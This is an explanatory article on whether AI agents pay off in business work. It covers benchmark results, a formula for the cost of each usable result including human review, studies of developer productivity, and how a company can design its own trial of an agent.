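The value of a success helps reconcile the two views. Suppose an agent has a 12% chance of solving a chip-design problem, and a solution would save $20,000. An attempt is then worth $2,400 on average, so a company could pay $51 for the model and several hundred dollars for an engineer to check the result, and still come out well ahead. But if a task is worth only $40, a $51 attempt loses money even when the agent always succeeds. An agent with a low success rate can therefore be profitable if the task is valuable enough and someone catches the failures.

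### Handing over whole processes

One argument against handing whole processes to AI agents is that every extra step is another chance to fail. Shrout's *Correct work, measured* presents the first results of PINNACLE, a benchmark of office jobs from the testing firm Signal65. On a five-step IT workflow, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished 83% of the time and the small open model Gemma-4-31B about 17%. If steps fail independently, those results imply success rates of about 96% and 70% per step, so a moderate difference at each step becomes a much larger one over the whole job.

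In SWE-CoWork, the best agents passed about 63% of the tests but finished under 8% of the assignments, which supports the same warning. But the warning is too general, because some processes are evidently short and regular enough to hand over to agents. In Signal65's tests, which ran until the end of August 2026, nine of the 44 model configurations completed at least 95% of whole jobs when the data was in good order.

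Even then, a company has to plan for the failures. Shrout gives the example of a job that runs 10,000 times a month with 98% success, which leaves 200 failures for somebody to catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. Misfiling 200 documents would be a nuisance, but paying the wrong supplier 200 times would probably end the project.

### Choosing by field and testing on your own work

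GDPx somewhat supports choosing a model by field, since no model led in every domain, but its domain scores come from too few tasks to separate models that score similarly. Signal65 offers better evidence. It weights the same measurements differently for five kinds of job, and three models come first in at least one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leads for knowledge workers, data analysts and executives. GPT-5.6 Sol leads for IT, although its margin over Opus 5 is too small to mean much. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, leads for customer service.

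GLM-5.2 ranks first in customer service because Signal65 bases 40% of the score in that field on not making things up. When the documents didn't contain the answer, GLM-5.2 invented one 1.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that considers invented answers less important would give them a lower weight and might get a different winner. The ranking by field therefore depends on a judgment about which errors are worst, which a company can make better than a benchmark's designers can.

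*Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) shows how widely a model's results can differ between a private test and a public one. On a set of fixes to the developer's own production code, Gemini 4 Carbon had 17 clean runs out of 20, or 85%. Its GDPx score is 10.9%. Anyone relying on GDPx alone would have badly underestimated how useful Carbon was for this work.

The trial also revealed two problems that launch benchmark scores don't show. Carbon took about 30 minutes per fix, and four simultaneous sessions used up the quota of a $99.99 monthly plan in two hours, cutting off four runs mid-fix. For a team that needs quick repairs during the working day, these problems could matter more than a few points on any benchmark.

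Twenty runs are too few to rank similar models, though. Carbon beat its predecessor Argon by a single run, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. The 85% is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval would be about 64% to 95% even if the runs were independent.

A company should also check that it can use the model. Januschewsky couldn't test Argon in October because it never appeared in his company's Google account. Google's documentation listed no EU region for Argon, which rules it out for firms that must process their data in Europe.

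### The cost of a usable result

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 different tasks and has a person check every result. It pays for 1,000 attempts and 1,000 reviews, but can use only the results that pass. The cost of each usable result is therefore

(cost per attempt + cost of review) / success rate.

The table below applies the formula to the GDPx costs that HelenTech reports for Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. The results are only illustrative, because the table treats the GDPx score as a success rate, which it isn't, and each cost as the price of one attempt. The review costs are also assumptions.

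| Review cost per attempt | Carbon at $16 | Carbon at $32 | Opus 5.5 at $51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $147 | $294 | $425 |
| $100 | $1,064 | $1,211 | $1,258 |
| $400 | $3,817 | $3,963 | $3,758 |

The $32 column shows Carbon's cost if SemiAnalysis used the launch discount, which ended on November 30. Januschewsky always budgets at the normal price, because a workflow that is worth running only at the discounted price becomes a problem when the discount ends.

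Without review, Carbon costs about a third as much as Opus per usable result. With a $100 review, it costs only 15% less, because most of the money for either model then goes to people checking failed work. Carbon remains cheaper until a review costs about $331 if each Carbon attempt costs $16, or about $156 if each attempt costs $32. Above those prices, Opus's slightly higher success rate saves more in wasted reviews than Carbon saves in model fees.

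These break-even points are less precise than they look. By the rough method used earlier, Carbon's score has a standard error of 2.2 points. A usable result with a $100 review would cost $1,333 if Carbon's true success rate were 8.7%, and $885 if it were 13.1%. Opus's $1,258 is inside that range. A company that found Opus and Carbon equally reliable on its own tasks should buy the cheaper one.

The formula applies to a stream of different tasks and may not hold for retries of the same task. If Opus can solve 12 tasks in every 100 and always fails the other 88, the first pass costs $15,100 including review and produces 12 usable results. Retrying the 88 failures costs another $13,288 and produces nothing, which raises the cost per usable result from $1,258 to $2,366. If each retry instead had an independent 12% chance of success, the second pass would produce about 11 more usable results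 at the same cost per result as the first. A company can find out which case is closer to the truth by rerunning a few dozen failures before it pays for automatic retries.

If a person redoes every task the agent fails, the agent saves money only when doing the task by hand costs more than the agent's cost per usable result. With a $100 review, Opus would be worth trying on tasks that cost more than $1,258 to do by hand. Two days of a specialist's time could well cost that much, so even a 12% success rate might save money on such tasks. At a 60% success rate, the threshold would fall to about $252.

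Signal65 measured something close to the formula with the review cost left out. Shrout included the cost of tokens from failed attempts in the cost of each correct job, which came to $1.36 with Claude Opus 5 and $1.09 with Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much cheaper model. Haiku completed only 28.9% of the jobs, so most of the money spent running it went to failed attempts.

Even a small review cost makes Opus cheaper than Haiku per usable result. Opus completed about 95% of the jobs at roughly $1.29 per attempt, while Haiku cost about $0.32 per attempt. If a person spent $10 checking each result, a usable one would cost about $12 from Opus and $36 from Haiku. Haiku is cheaper only if checking is nearly free, for example when a program can test the answer.

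The cost of an attempt also varies with the work. Carbon cost about $16 per task on GDPx, but Rijo reports $5.63 on Google's test of visual office work, and Artificial Analysis measured $7.76 on its general index at the standard price. Neither a benchmark's cost per task nor its score transfers to a company's own tasks.

A company that tests a model only at its top reasoning setting could pay more for worse results. On GDP.pdf, the test of questions about long documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" setting and 28.0% at the more expensive "xhigh" setting. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at "high" matched Carbon on the general index for less than half of Carbon's standard cost.

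### What happened at work

Two large studies of programmers measured gains in real jobs, which no benchmark can do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is accepted.

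The company reached its target only in the tenth month, and the mandate itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they gained experience. The share of changes that the company later reverted stayed flat, as did the share that later needed fixes. The extra changes were also larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

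This is good evidence that agents can help a lot with ordinary programming. It isn't a randomized experiment, however, and He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 50% at the observed level of use when they control more strictly for the calendar month. They also consider the company an unusually favorable place for AI because it didn't limit spending on the tools.

The flat revert rate is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because if output doubles and the share of bad changes stays the same, the number of bad changes also doubles. Each reviewer also handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment while automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Some mistakes may not have been found yet, particularly ones that nobody would notice until the code needed changing again.

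*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases (finished versions for users) by 30%.

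Demirer and colleagues explain the drop mainly by the human work that remains. Suppose a feature takes six hours to write and four hours for people to review, test and release. If an agent makes the writing five times as fast, the feature takes 5.2 hours instead of ten, so output rises by 92% while writing speed rises by 400%. Even if the writing took no time, the four human hours would remain, and output would rise by only 150%. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages, which is when such bottlenecks matter most.

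The paper's data leaves out most internal business software, an important gap for companies. It also offers only indirect evidence of quality, from downloads and ratings. The data shows more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total use, which could mean that the new apps were worse or that users hadn't found them yet.

Evidence from other kinds of work is weaker. Mills, in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, reports on a survey of 2,005 executives in 17 industries. 79% said their organizations had agents in production, but only 20% described broad use across several functions. On average, they said 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded over two years had delivered the value they expected.

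The 49% covers all AI initiatives, not only agents, and it isn't a failure rate, because a project can make money while falling short of an optimistic forecast. The survey's lead author also told Mills that some respondents may have counted chatbots as agents. All the answers are the executives' own assessments, and only 15% said they had fully linked their AI spending to profit and loss.

The most common obstacle, which 46% of executives named, was putting the saved time to use. That fits the two studies of programmers, where later steps in the process limited the gains. But Genpact sells help with reorganizing work around AI, so a finding that the obstacle is the organization rather than the technology suits its business. It also sponsors a *Newsweek* webinar on the subject.

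Genpact's own operations are a useful check on the advice about whole processes. The company sells this kind of change and has 180 agents running, yet in one of its legal entities, people are still involved in most journal entries, with about 40% now going through without manual work. Journal entries and invoices are fairly ordinary work, which suggests that agents have useful applications well beyond SemiAnalysis's demanding fields, though this is little evidence of where most of the revenue will come from.

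### How low scores and real gains fit together

The developers whose output doubled used older models than those tested on GDPx. The newest model He and colleagues mention is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which would probably have scored below Opus 5.5's 12.0%. A model can evidently fail most of GDPx's tasks and still be very useful at work.

A hypothetical team has 100 tasks a week. Seventy are routine and take a person two hours each, and 30 are hard and take six hours each, for a total of 320 hours. An agent succeeds at 90% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones.

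The team gives the agent only the routine tasks and spends half an hour checking each result. The checking takes 35 hours, and redoing the seven failures takes another 14. With 180 hours for the hard tasks, the week's work now takes 229 hours, so the team can do about 40% more in the same time. This agent would score 10% on a benchmark made from the 30 hard tasks.

If the team also tried the agent on the hard tasks, and each check took an hour, it would spend 30 hours on checking and 162 on redoing the 27 failures, a total of 192 hours for work that used to take 180. Much of the benefit comes from knowing which tasks not to give the agent, and a benchmark like GDPx can help by identifying some kinds of work where agents are likely to fail.

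The real studies show similarly uneven results. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely visible in older code, a difference that a single company-wide success rate would have hidden.

### Running a trial

A company can answer most of its questions with a small trial. It should draw the tasks at random from recent work, because people who choose examples by hand tend to pick tidy ones, and agents can do much better on those. Signal65 ran office jobs on well-organized data and on data as companies often keep it, with duplicates, contradictions and half-finished migrations. The median configuration's completion rate was about 28 percentage points lower on the messy data, and one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell by 64 points.

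Only two of the 44 configurations completed at least 95% of the messy jobs. Claude Opus 5 did better on them than on the jobs with organized data, with 98.3% compared with 92.5%. Signal65 created the messy data itself, and a company's real files may be more or less messy. NVIDIA and AMD supplied hardware and engineering time for the project, but Shrout writes that neither could veto results, and the model scores were the same on both companies' chips.

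An accounts department could copy this design with, say, 80 closed supplier disputes. It would hide the outcomes and run the agent on each dispute twice, once with the original folder and once with a cleaned-up copy. If the agent settled 55% correctly from the original folders and 85% from the clean ones, cleaning would help it settle 24 more of the 80 disputes correctly, and the company could compare that gain with the cost of cleaning. If it settled 55% correctly in both cases, cleaning wouldn't help, and the company would need another model or a narrower task.

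The department should write down what counts as acceptable before it sees any results. Otherwise a reviewer who likes the agent may forgive a missing attachment, while a skeptical colleague fails the same work. Partial credit makes sense for a draft that a person will finish, but not for a payment that the agent will send itself. Including some disputes that employees handled, without telling reviewers which ones, also makes the comparison fairer, since people make mistakes too.

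Reviewers should record the minutes they spend on every result, including those they reject or correct. These minutes determine the review cost in the formula. The GDPx example suggests that this cost can exceed the model's fee. Since reviewers may start approving work without reading it closely, as seems to have happened at He and colleagues' company, the department could slip in a few results with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

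Serious errors need a separate count because an average success rate treats a missing comma and an invented contract term as the same failure, although a company could tolerate far more missing commas than invented terms. Some of the test disputes should have no answer in the files, so that the department can check whether the agent says so or invents one. An invented answer can pass unnoticed into the next step, while a missing one usually causes only a delay.

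Finding rare errors also takes many tasks. If the agent makes no serious errors in 80 disputes, the true rate could still be nearly 4%, or almost 400 serious errors in 10,000 disputes. Where one such error would be very damaging, a clean trial of this size isn't enough to justify removing the human check.

The company should run the agent with the same tools, reasoning setting and usage limits it will have in normal use, and calculate the cost at the normal price. It should then keep the tasks private and reuse them. New models are appearing about once a week in November 2026, so the trial's winner might not stay the best choice for long. Rerunning 80 saved disputes is much cheaper than designing another trial.
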